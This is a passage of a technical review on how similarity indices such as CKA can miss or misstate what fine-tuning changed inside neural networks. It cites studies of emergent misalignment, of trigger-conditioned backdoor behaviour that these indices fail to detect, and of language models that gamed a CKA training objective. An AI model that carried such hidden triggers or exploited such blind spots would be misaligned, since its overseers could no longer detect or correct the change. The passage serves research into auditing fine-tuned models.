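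*ReSi* tests the objection more directly by comparing individual predictions. For BERT on film reviews, CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was −0.06, but its correlation with differences in predictions was 0.48. For Procrustes distance, the figures were −0.14 and 0.40. The objection is therefore serious, since the same scores are almost unrelated to differences in accuracy but moderately correlated with differences in predictions. The choice of behavioural measure could also explain some of the weak results in Ding and colleagues' benchmark.

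Models with the same outputs can still work differently inside, as *ReSi* acknowledges. Predictions are therefore a good standard for judging whether fine-tuning changed what a model does on the tested inputs, but a weaker one for judging how the model does it.

### High CKA between models that give different answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, examined how CKA relates to the answers newer language models give. They compared 14 models from several companies and research groups, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. For each pair of models, they computed CKA separately on the problems where the two models gave the same answer and on those where their answers differed.

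CKA was higher where the answers differed (0.951) than where they agreed (0.906), and this was true of 83 of the 91 pairs. It was also higher on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). Usama and Chang conclude that the models represent the problems in similar ways but reason about them differently.

The results show that two models with a high CKA can still give different answers. The claim that disagreement raises CKA is much less secure, because each comparison uses two different sets of problems. Two models that both fail a mathematics problem will usually give different numbers, whereas on a multiple-choice question they can easily choose the same wrong option. The two sets therefore probably mix the four subjects in different proportions, and a mixture of subjects can raise CKA without any change in the models. The number of problems in each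 set also varied from pair to pair, and ordinary CKA is biased upwards when there are few inputs.

The pattern was less uniform when Usama and Chang looked at each subject separately. Harder problems had a higher CKA than easier ones in science and truthfulness, but a lower CKA in mathematics (0.76 compared with 0.89). There was almost no difference in common sense. The paper also reports identical results for an index based on five nearest neighbours and one based on ten, which is a reason for some caution about its supporting checks.

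None of these comparisons pairs a base model with its own tuned version, where the pattern may differ. In the earlier study of noisy tuning data, which compared models tuned from the same base, Qwen2's CKA was lower on the examples where noise had changed the prediction. A researcher can also split inputs by whether the prediction changed for any base and tuned model that answer the same questions. The two sets should be equal in size and contain the same mix of subjects.

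### When two indices disagree

A fine-tuned layer might score 0.97 on CKA and 0.80 on PWCCA when compared with the same layer in the base model. The two indices use different scales, so the lower PWCCA score doesn't by itself indicate a larger change. Each index needs its own baseline, such as its score between two fine-tuning runs that differ only in random seed.

| Index | Base and tuned | Two tuning runs | Distance from base, relative to distance between runs |
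|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.03 / 0.01 = 3 |
| PWCCA | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.20 / 0.18 = 1.1 |

In this invented example, only CKA clearly detects an effect of fine-tuning, even though its score is higher than PWCCA's. Most of the change PWCCA measures is no more than the ordinary difference between runs.

If the indices still disagree after this adjustment, the direction of the disagreement suggests where to look.

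| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| CKA finds little change, CCA finds a lot | The change is in small components | Whether a classifier trained on those components alone performs differently in the two models |
| CKA finds a lot of change, CCA finds little | The same directions remain, but with different strengths | The singular values of both layers |
| CKA finds a lot of change, RSA with ranked distances finds little | A few inputs moved very far | The score without those inputs |
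| CCA finds a lot of change, SVCCA finds little | The change is in components that SVCCA discards | The score with a higher variance threshold |
| Procrustes finds more change at original size than at unit norm | Fine-tuning made the activations larger or smaller overall | The norms of both representations |

These explanations describe the kind of change, but not whether it affected the model's behaviour. When CCA detects a change and CKA doesn't, for example, the researcher can replace the small components of the tuned model's activations with the base model's and run the remaining layers. If the tuned model's answers move back towards the base model's, CKA missed a change that affected behaviour. If they stay the same, CKA's low weighting of that change was justified, at least for the inputs tested.

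## Can a fine-tuning change that decides behaviour leave the score almost untouched?

A tuned model can behave very differently from its base even when a similarity index scores the two close to 1. This happens when fine-tuning adds the same vector to every input's activations, because centring removes that vector before the comparison. It also happens when fine-tuning changes a direction that has little variance but a strong effect on later layers, or when the change appears only on inputs missing from the sample.

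### One vector added to every input

Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector v to all n rows of a layer's representation X. If e is a column of n ones, the tuned representation is

Y = X + evᵀ

Centring multiplies a representation by H = I − eeᵀ/n. The average of a column of ones is 1, so He = 0 and

HY = HX + (He)vᵀ = HX

The two centred representations are identical. CKA is therefore 1, every canonical correlation is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0, however long v is. RSA with Euclidean distances gives a perfect score even without centring, because v cancels out of the difference between any two inputs:

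(xᵢ + v) − (xⱼ + v) = xᵢ − xⱼ

In the four-input layer from the start, adding 100 to the first dimension changes its raw activations from 7, 3, 6 and 4 to 107, 103, 106 and 104. The average also rises by 100, from 5 to 105, so the centred values stay the same. If the next layer gives one answer when this dimension is below 50 and another when it is above 50, all four answers change.

The score is exactly 1 only at the layer where fine-tuning adds the shift. Later layers are non-linear, so the same shift affects their response to some inputs more than others, and CKA can fall there. A researcher looking for the layer that fine-tuning altered could then pick a later layer by mistake.

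Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning the language model Gemma 3 12B produced changes close to a uniform shift. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. In one task, the model learned to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in invented scenarios where the options weren't labelled as risky or safe. They then tested whether it could describe itself as risk-seeking or cautious.

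An adapter on one layer was enough to change the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The absolute cosine between almost every pair of these 40 vectors was close to 1, so the adapter shifted the representations of almost all the tokens along nearly the same line.

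They also replaced the adapter with a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the activations, and trained it directly. It did at least as well as LoRA on the self-description test. In this task, they added the vector to the output of one layer's feed-forward block, at the last token before the answer. They computed no similarity index, but if each row of the representation is that output for one prompt, CKA between the outputs with and without the vector is exactly 1, because CKA subtracts the mean across prompts. The output is then normalised before it joins the layer's other activations, so after that step the shift is only roughly constant.

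The adapter is a less certain case, because absolute cosines don't show whether the vectors had the same sign or the same length. Suppose it adds varying amounts of a new direction, unrelated to the existing ones. If s² is the variance of those amounts across inputs and the λs are the variances of the base model's principal components, then

CKA = √[Σλ² / (Σλ² + s⁴)]

In a layer with 25 directions of equal variance, the inputs' average squared distance from the centre is 1. If fine-tuning adds a vector that points the same way for every input, and its length averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, CKA is 0.98. If the vector has length 2 for every input but points the opposite way for half of them, CKA is 0.05. In both cases, the absolute cosine between the vectors added to any two inputs is 1.

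The adapter's vectors seem unlikely to change sign often in these models. In a task about numerical functions, their average also worked as a steering vector, though less reliably than the adapter itself. If the signs had changed often, the vectors would mostly have cancelled out in the average.

It is unclear how much ordinary fine-tuning works this way. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained steering vectors with reinforcement learning and improved mathematical performance about as much as full fine-tuning did for nearly all combinations of model and dataset. In most cases, LoRA closed the remaining gap. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) provides contrary evidence. It trained a rank-1 adapter on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and recovered 73% to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. But steering along the adapter's directions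 gave inconclusive results, and noticeable effects required vectors more than 50 times as large as normal activations. A rank-1 adapter applies its direction with a strength that depends on the input. If the change in behaviour comes from that dependence, centring won't remove it.

### Constant shifts after narrow fine-tuning

The averaged activation differences described at the start are more direct evidence that fine-tuning produces such shifts without anyone designing them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested 33 models tuned from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had taught them false facts, harmful advice, a fondness for cats or a word-guessing game. An AI agent that had the activation-difference results and could send five prompts to the base and tuned models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in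 91% of cases. An agent without those results identified it in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

These numbers show that the average difference carries information about the fine-tuning, but not that it affects what the model does. To test the effect, the study ran the base and tuned models side by side on the tuning data. At every token, it replaced the part of the tuned activation that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part of the base activation. If P is the projection onto that direction, the new activation is

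P h_base + (I − P) h_tuned

In all three models tested, this replacement made the tuning data harder to predict, much more so than the same replacement along random differences between activations. On ordinary text, it improved predictions in two of the three. The direction therefore helped the models predict the tuning data but made two of them worse at predicting ordinary text.

The study didn't compute any similarity index. Centring would remove the average difference but keep any variation along the same direction. The replacement removed both, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from each.

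Tuning a model for general conversation left little or no trace, but narrow fine-tuning still left a clear one when it followed broad tuning. In five cases where the models had learned false facts, the agent did about as well when they were compared with the original pretrained model instead of the conversationally tuned one.

### A small direction with a large effect

Centring leaves a change in a low-variance direction intact, but the weighting in the index can make it almost disappear.

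Suppose a layer has 4,096 principal components, one with a variance of 100 and the rest with a variance of 0.01 each. The next layer's decision is the sum of 0.1 times the large component and 20 times one of the small ones. The large component contributes a standard deviation of 1 to the decision and the small one contributes 2, so the small one accounts for 80% of the decision's variance. If fine-tuning replaces the small component's response pattern with an unrelated one, the decisions before and after have a correlation of only 0.2.

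CKA falls by about one part in a hundred million, and the squared Procrustes distance at unit norm is 0.0001. Mean CCA is still 0.9998, because it averages over 4,096 components and this change affects only one. CCA-type indices did well in the component-deletion test because that test removed hundreds of small components at once.

For a small change ε along a new direction, the effect on behaviour is roughly gε, where g is how strongly the later layers respond to that direction. The squared Procrustes distance grows with ε² and the drop in CKA with ε⁴, and neither depends on g. Fine-tuning should also tend to favour directions with a large g, because training follows the gradient and a small step along such a direction changes the output most.

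Some of the best evidence on directions that decide behaviour comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose layers have 5,120 dimensions. Nadaf ran the model twice on each existing response, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful. The response was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected only the description of the speaker. A few directions captured much of this difference, and they overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects.

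Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing these directions from its activations at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. Nadaf also added a vector from the same subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning. This produced misalignment that rose with the vector's size, up to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

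These results show that a few directions can decide behaviour, but they don't show that those directions have low variance. Nadaf reports no similarity index, and a few directions can hold most of a layer's variance, as outlier dimensions do. He does find that broad misalignment depends unusually strongly on a related set of directions in weight space. The loss he used to measure behaviour curved about seven times as sharply along these directions as along random ones. This supports the idea of a large g, although for weights rather than activations.

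The experiment that adds a vector also shifts activations uniformly if every input received the same vector. In that case, CKA between the original and altered activations is exactly 1 at the layer where the vector is added, even at the dose that produced 45.4% misalignment. The results come from one model. Removing the directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being taught.

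Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied individual attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. They tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 576 heads, separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. For each tuned model, they selected the five heads that moved the base model's activations furthest towards a direction associated with misaligned answers. As the tuned model wrote its answers, they replaced those heads' outputs with the base model's.

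| Tuning data | Misaligned answers, tuned model | With five selected heads from the base | With five random heads from the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Less than 1% of the heads accounted for most of the misalignment in two of the three models. The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, so disturbing those layers doesn't explain the result. However, the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers per prompt in each condition.

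Haseeb and Tahir computed no index either, but one of their measurements suggests that an index would have changed little. At layer 23, fine-tuning raised the average cosine between an activation and the misalignment direction by 0.07 to 0.09. If the cosine in the base model was close to zero, that direction accounted for less than 1% of the tuned activation's squared length. The cosine also rose on all ten prompts tested, in every model, so the change is partly a uniform shift, and centring would remove that part.

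### A change that the sample doesn't contain

A fine-tuned model may differ from its base only on texts that contain a trigger. If no sampled text contains the trigger, the two models' representations of the sample are identical and every index gives a perfect score. If one in 10,000 texts contains the trigger, a random sample of 1,000 misses it about 90% of the time.

Including triggered texts helps only in the right proportion. Suppose the trigger adds a vector of length 2 to the activations, along a new direction, in the layer with 25 equal directions used above. The formula then gives these scores:

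| Share of inputs with the trigger | CKA |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.9998 |
| 1% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| All | 1 |

Centring explains the last row. If every text contains the trigger, the same vector is added to every text's representation, and centring removes it. A researcher who knows the trigger and scores texts with and without it separately would get 1 both times. Reporting domains separately is otherwise a good way to stop one kind of text from hiding a change in another, but here only the mixed sample shows the change.

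Wang and colleagues found a case in which CKA would miss the change at the altered layer even on a mixed sample. They trained a model to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. Adding a steering vector to the last token of every prompt was enough to teach this, with nearly 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The vector was the same with or without the trigger, so CKA is 1 at the output where it is added, for any mixture of prompts.

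They suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that it picks up information favouring risk from the trigger when the trigger is present. As evidence, which they call preliminary, they report that the trigger stopped working when they restored the base model's attention queries (the vectors that determine where a token attends) at the last token. If this explanation is right and the sample contains prompts both with and without the trigger, the difference between them should appear in later layers.

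### High CKA after a collapse in accuracy

The misalignment experiments above measure behaviour but report no similarity scores for the same models. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to make a model lose what it learned from particular texts. One method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to make those texts less probable.

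Xu and colleagues used 100 rounds of gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a language model with six billion parameters, forget a set of texts. They then briefly retrained it on those texts and checked whether its accuracy on them returned.

| Learning rate | Accuracy before | After unlearning | After relearning | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 78.9% | 16.8% | 80.8% | High |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% | High |
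| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | Low, even after relearning |

At the lowest learning rate, accuracy also fell on texts the model was supposed to retain, from 65.5% to 14.4%, then returned to 65.2%. Before this recovery, the model was nearly useless on both the forgotten and the retained texts, yet CKA stayed high. The comparison used the unlearned texts as inputs, and retained texts led to similar conclusions, so a missing kind of input can't explain the high score.

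Xu and colleagues interpret high CKA to mean that the model still has the knowledge but can't express it. The relearning results only partly support this, because training on the forgotten texts could have taught the model some of the material again. But the same training did almost nothing for the model tuned at the highest rate, so the first two models had evidently kept something the third had lost. CKA correctly distinguished them and failed only as a measure of how much the model's behaviour had changed.

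They explain the collapse by arguing that a small change near the output can ruin a model's answers while leaving its earlier representations intact. If the change is in the output weights, no index computed on the hidden layers can detect it.

A shift in the average activation may also have contributed. For each layer, they measured how far the activations had moved in the plane of the original model's two largest principal components, which they say captures translation. At the lowest learning rate, the distance averaged over layers was 9.6 after unlearning and 2.1 after relearning. The activations therefore seem to have moved away and then most of the way back, and centring removes this kind of movement from CKA. The evidence is weak because the 95% intervals from four random seeds overlap (0.6 to 18.6 after unlearning, −0.2 to 4.4 after relearning). At the highest learning rate, the distance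 was 133 after unlearning and still 105 after relearning.

### Do the layers that change most matter most?

A low score in one layer can also draw attention away from the layers a model relies on for its task. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compares those layers with the ones that change most. It covers full fine-tuning of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for sentiment, question answering and translation. Across models and tasks, the largest changes measured by CKA were in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

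The study applied edge attribution patching to find the parts each tuned model used for its task. This method scores the connections between components such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks. It compares a normal input with a corrupted version that masks the important words, then multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient of the task score. The product estimates how much worse the model would perform on the task if that connection carried the corrupted signal.

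The 400 highest-scoring connections were enough to keep at least 90% of the original performance. Replacing their signals with corrupted ones reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The highest-scoring connections were concentrated in a few layers, which often differed from the layers that changed most. The study concludes that the size of an internal change is only weakly correlated with its causal relevance.

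That conclusion is weaker evidence about CKA than it seems. The study mainly compared importance with changes in attention patterns, measured by KL divergence. It reports the CKA results in an appendix and gives no correlation coefficient between importance and either kind of change. It gives the size of the late changes as "0.7 to 0.9" without specifying whether this is the score or the drop from 1.

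The importance scores also describe only the tuned model. A connection can be essential to the task without having changed, if the base model already used it the same way. To find out which changes mattered, the researchers would have had to replace the tuned model's signals with the base model's, as Haseeb and Tahir did.

Another of the study's experiments comes closer to showing cause. The researchers found components important for two tasks, froze them, and tuned the rest of the model on one task. Performance on the other task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning, so changes to those components probably caused some of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning. But the researchers didn't compare this with freezing an equal number of random components, which might also have helped, because freezing any components limits how far a model can change.

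### Checking the average difference

Checking for a uniform shift costs almost nothing, because the researcher already has both sets of activations. If δ is the average of yᵢ − xᵢ over all inputs, the total change splits into two parts:

average of ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² = ‖δ‖² + average of ‖yᵢ − xᵢ − δ‖²

Centring removes exactly the first part. In the earlier example of an added vector with an average length of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, that part is 4 out of 4.04, or 99% of the change. Reporting this share alongside CKA would show how much of the change it cannot measure. The average should be computed separately for each token position, since each position can have its own shift.

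A large δ may still be irrelevant to behaviour. A researcher can test this by adding δ to the base model's activations to see whether the tuned behaviour appears, then subtracting it from the tuned model's activations to see whether the behaviour disappears. Both tests should use δ at its natural size. The steering experiments in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used the largest multiple of the vector that still gave coherent text, so they show what the direction represents but not what it does at its natural size.

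The average difference misses changes that cancel out across inputs, and it may reveal little after broad fine-tuning. But it can sometimes reveal a hidden trigger behaviour on inputs that lack the trigger. In the risky-choice model that Wang and colleagues trained with a steering vector, the vector is added on every prompt.

### Probing for a particular property

A probe, the simple classifier used in earlier sections to measure what a layer encodes, can find a low-variance direction because it can give that direction a large weight. Each layer needs its own probe, trained on labelled examples of the property, but this training takes little compute compared with fine-tuning.

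The way a probe is trained determines what it can detect. If the researcher trains a separate probe on each model, the constant term in each classifier can absorb a uniform shift in the activations, and both probes may reach the same accuracy. If the researcher instead trains one probe on the base model and applies it unchanged to the tuned model, its accuracy falls if the activations have shifted or rotated relative to the direction it uses. Comparing the two designs shows whether fine-tuning removed the information or only moved it.

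*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* used a variant that needs no training. It applied the model's own output layer to the activations of earlier layers and measured how well the resulting predictions matched the correct answer. Fine-tuning improved these predictions, mostly in the later layers. The method may underestimate what the early layers contain, since the output layer was not trained on their activations.

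Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* that a probe can test only for properties that have been labelled. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. This let them follow individual features through the training of an image model, whereas CKA doesn't show whether two layers contain the same features. The method requires a separate autoencoder for each layer and checkpoint, and the features can differ from one training run to the next. Neither probes nor autoencoders show whether the model uses what they find.

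### Patching activations between the models

Patching directly tests whether the model uses a change in its activations to produce the behaviour. The researcher runs both models on the same text, copies some activations from one into the other, and lets the rest of the computation continue. Copying tuned activations into the base model tests whether they are enough to produce the new behaviour. Copying base activations into the tuned model tests whether the behaviour depends on what fine-tuning changed there.

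When Haseeb and Tahir copied the five selected heads from the tuned models into the base model, its activations moved towards the misalignment direction by 22% of the full difference for the medical model, 48% for the financial one and 52% for the sports one. The medical model's misalignment also fell least in the opposite experiment. This agreement between the two experiments makes it more likely that the direction they traced was connected to the behaviour.

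Searching for those heads meant testing 368 heads on 50 prompts, which takes 18,400 patched runs for each tuned model before any answers are generated. Edge attribution patching replaces most of these runs with a gradient estimate, but the estimate needs to be checked against actual patched runs. Copying a whole layer's activations takes only one run per prompt. It also copies the effects of everything that changed in the layers below, so it shows that the change has happened by that depth but not where it began.

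A patch can also mislead, because the receiving model may never have encountered such a combination of activations and may fail for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning change. Copying random components from the same layers, as Haseeb and Tahir did, helps to distinguish these failures from ones the change causes. Removing a component can instead understate its importance if other parts of the network make up for the loss. Nadaf tried three times to edit the misalignment out of a finished model's weights and failed each time. After the sharpest edit, about 97% of the activation pattern he had linked to misalignment formed again within the subspace he had cleared.

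## Can the score be moved without changing what the model does?

Later layers don't use everything about the activations they receive, so a similarity score can rise or fall substantially while the model's outputs stay the same.

### Two ways to change a layer and keep the outputs

One way, already familiar from CCA, is to transform the activations h with an invertible matrix A and let the next layer's weights W undo it:

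(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh

CKA also stays the same if A is a rotation, but it changes if A stretches some directions more than others. Stretching the shortest side of the earlier box tenfold gave a CKA of 0.71, and stretching it a hundredfold gave 0.02. In both cases, dividing the next layer's weights on that dimension by the same factor would keep the outputs the same. Davari and colleagues multiplied artificial representations by random invertible matrices and found that CKA fell to 0 even when the matrices had small entries.

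The other way is to move activations along a direction v that the next layer ignores, so that Wv = 0 and

W(h + cv) = Wh

for any c. A classifier that computes ten class scores from 64 dimensions ignores at least 54 directions. The amount c can differ from input to input. Giving a few inputs a large c therefore creates outliers, which can lower or raise CKA as described earlier, without affecting the outputs.

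In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) found that two networks can have similar representations without similar functions, and vice versa. They analysed two-layer linear networks mathematically and simulated non-linear ones.

### What transformers allow

In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which every later block reads. If the stream's representation changes, adjusting only the next layer is therefore not enough to keep the model's behavior the same. According to *ARO* (2026), keeping it exactly the same requires changing all the matrices that read from or write to the stream together.

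Normalisation narrows the choice of A. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides a token's activations by their overall length before they enter a block. Rotating the activations doesn't change their length, so one can rotate them between blocks without changing the model's output, after merging the normalisation's learned scale factors into neighbouring weights. *QuaRot* (2024) cites a theorem by Ashkboos and colleagues for this result. Stretching one dimension changes the length by a different factor for each token, so a fixed change to the weights generally can't undo it.

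LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts each token's average over the dimensions. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all dimensions increase equally, so arbitrary rotations can change the model's output. But *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that LayerNorm can be rewritten as RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which makes arbitrary rotations possible again without changing the output.

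Rotating the residual stream can't change CKA, Procrustes distance or RSA with Euclidean distances, but it can change a plain cosine between base and tuned activations.

In the residual stream, it is also harder to change the similarity score by adding activity along directions the model ignores. A language model's output layer computes logits for tens of thousands of tokens from a few thousand dimensions, so almost every direction probably affects its output at least slightly. RMSNorm also divides by the vector's overall size, so adding activity along an ignored direction shrinks the activity along all the others.

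The restriction isn't tight, though. In the earlier example of a layer with 25 directions of equal variance, adding a direction with only about 35% of the layer's original variance lowers CKA to 0.5. If the activations average zero, this makes the activation vectors about 16% longer, and later layers could probably learn to compensate for most of the change.

Activations inside a block can be changed more freely without affecting the model's output. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors called values, which another matrix maps into the residual stream. Multiplying one dimension of the values by ten and dividing the matching weights in that matrix by ten changes nothing downstream, but it can change CKA between the old and new values.

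### Training a network towards a chosen CKA map

Davari and colleagues tested how far training could exploit this freedom. They started from a small image network trained on CIFAR-10 and computed its CKA map, the table of CKA scores between every pair of its layers. They then chose a target map and trained the network further with a two-part loss:

loss = distillation loss + λ Σ ln cosh(Mᵢⱼ − Tᵢⱼ)

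The distillation loss penalises outputs that differ from the original network's. In the second part, M is the current map and T is the target. The function ln cosh behaves like a squared error for small differences and an absolute error for large ones.

The weight λ started at 500. The procedure multiplied it by 0.8 whenever validation accuracy had dropped by more than a set tolerance, and divided it by 0.8 otherwise. Training therefore weighted the target map as heavily as possible without losing much accuracy. The estimator was debiased, so bias from small samples can't explain the results.

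| Network and kernel | Accuracy before | First and last layers made similar | All layers made similar | All layers made dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, linear | 85.9% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Small network, RBF, σ = 0.8 of median | 85.9% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Small network, RBF, σ = 0.4 of median | 85.9% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| Vision transformer, linear | 88.7% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 85.2% |

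With the linear kernel, pushing the small network's scores in either direction lowered its accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Its average accuracy on corrupted images, originally 66.0%, stayed between 65.5% and 66.0%. The same method produced maps of the scores that resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, while keeping accuracy at 85.3% or higher.

Making all the layers dissimilar reduced the vision transformer's performance by 3.5 points. This may be because residual connections make it hard for neighbouring layers to differ, but Davari and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and the result comes from one small model.

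They also took ResNet-34 networks with two, four and five times the usual width, whose maps show the block of similar later layers discussed earlier. Training these networks to match the map of a normal-width network removed the block. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at twice the usual width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. The altered maps still resembled the target when the inputs were scans of lymph node tissue instead of CIFAR-10 photographs. Testing on inputs from a new domain helps against many accidental distortions, but it would not have exposed this distortion.

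Models with similar accuracy can still give different answers. Here they could in principle disagree on up to 28.7% of images, though the distillation loss makes that much disagreement unlikely.

The maps also compare layers within one network, whereas a fine-tuning study compares one layer before and after. The arccosine of CKA is an angle that obeys the triangle inequality, so a change in the similarity between two layers sets a minimum on how much the layers themselves changed. Suppose the manipulation raises the CKA between the first and last layers from 0.3 (72.5 degrees) to 0.95 (18.2 degrees). The angles between each layer and its earlier version must then add up to at least 54.3 degrees. At least one of the two layers therefore has a CKA of 0.89 or less with its earlier version, even though accuracy has hardly changed.

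### What the altered activations looked like

Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network in which all layers had become similar, using the layer's two largest principal components. Before the manipulation, the ten classes overlapped around the centre. Afterwards, part of a single class had moved far from the rest in one direction. No term in the loss required this, but training produced the kind of shift that their theorem on moved groups describes.

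The plot covers only one layer, but it suggests how the trick worked. If the same few images have activations far from the rest in every layer, they can keep CKA high between all layers, as shared outliers do. A plot of the activations would show such a group.

### Language models trained for low CKA

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tried to lower the CKA between several models trained on the same data so that they would learn different features and together cope better with unfamiliar data. He trained the models one after another, and each new model's loss included its average CKA with a randomly chosen earlier model.

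This worked for image networks, where a low CKA did go with usefully different features. He trained the networks on ImageNet and then fitted a simple classifier to their combined activations for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The classifier's accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 29.8% when the networks differed only in their random starts.

Training with a CKA term failed for small language models trained on children's stories and tested on Simple English Wikipedia. The combined models had a cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error) of 7.69, against 7.68 for models trained without the term. Yunis suspected that the models were satisfying the objective in some trivial way, such as moving information between tokens. He tried averaging over tokens, comparing single tokens and projecting the activations onto random directions, but none of these helped.

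Yunis then computed CKA between the models' gradients at each layer. A gradient gives the change in activations that would most affect the prediction loss, so it depends on how later layers use those activations. In the image networks, training for low CKA also changed the similarity between gradients. In the language models, CKA between activations was low, but CKA between gradients stayed as high as for ordinary models. He concludes that the language models had learned to exploit the objective, lowering CKA while their output behaviour remained very similar.

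That is probably right, but gradient CKA is a form of CKA, so a few large gradients could dominate it. The unchanged prediction error independently supports the same conclusion, though an error averaged over several models shows only roughly whether they give the same answers.

### Noise that scores almost 1

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) studied what a high score requires in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, without using a network. They started with a table of random numbers and adjusted them directly until the table scored close to 1 against recordings from monkeys' brains. As they did this, they checked whether a classifier could read from the table what it could read from the recordings, such as whether the monkey had to attend to the colour or the motion of some dots.

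For one of the five sets of recordings, CKA came close to 1, but the classifier did worse on the optimised table than on the recordings. No single threshold for a good score applied everywhere. On another set, the score at which the table held 90% of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures.

The cause is how the indices weight principal components. The optimised table copied the largest component first. It captured smaller components early on when optimised for Procrustes similarity, but only at very high scores when optimised for CKA. A table that copies only the box's long direction and leaves the other two empty has a CKA of 0.999. Its score is 0.86 on Cloos and colleagues' version of Procrustes similarity, which rescales the angle to run from 0 to 1.

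They also optimised two measures at once to see which combinations of scores were possible. On the data they tested, a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse. A low Procrustes similarity can therefore help detect an artificially high CKA, but not an artificially low one, because Procrustes similarity would then be low as well.

The experiment shows that copying only the base model's largest components could satisfy a training term that rewards high CKA with the base. Because these tables of numbers don't compute anything, it doesn't show what a trained network would do.

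### Why ordinary fine-tuning may rarely do this

Davari and colleagues caution that such changes may never occur in many applications, and that caveat applies here too. Their networks changed in this way because part of the training loss favored it.

The mathematics of training supports the caveat. If W is the next layer's weight matrix and g is the gradient of the loss at that layer's output, the gradient at the current layer is Wᵀg. Its component along a direction v that the next layer ignores (Wv = 0) is vᵀWᵀg = (Wv)ᵀg = 0, so the task loss never pushes activations along v. Random variation or side effects of other weight changes could still move them, but not systematically. Deliberate manipulation is easy for the same reason. The task loss doesn't oppose movement along v, so even a lightly weighted similarity term is enough to move activations in that direction.

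Braun and colleagues offer another reason. They found that networks whose outputs withstand noise in the weights have much less freedom in how they represent their inputs. Ordinary training is noisy, so it may favour such networks, though this remains an open question for large language models.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have almost the same output distributions even when no linear map comes close to relating their representations. It also found dissimilar representations in CIFAR-10 classifiers that gave high probability to the same labels. Large differences can therefore arise without a similarity term in the training loss. A fine-tuned model starts from its base's weights, so it has less opportunity to drift this far than a separately trained one, particularly in a short run.

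### When the risk is real

The clearest case is a training loss that contains the index. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* uses linear CKA in a loss to make a replacement part imitate the original, then trains the network on the task and evaluates it by task performance. This design is sound, but it would be a mistake to report the final CKA as evidence that the part had kept the original's features, because the part was trained to optimize that score.

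Such a term can even fail to produce the similarity it rewards. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, trained networks to recognise imagined movements from EEG recordings, with a CKA term meant to make different people's representations more alike. CKA rose on the training batches, but agreement measured by RSA on held-out people fell from 0.153 to 0.135 as the weight of the term went from 0 to 30. Most of the variation came from the random seed, so the drop may be noise, but there was no sign of the intended rise.

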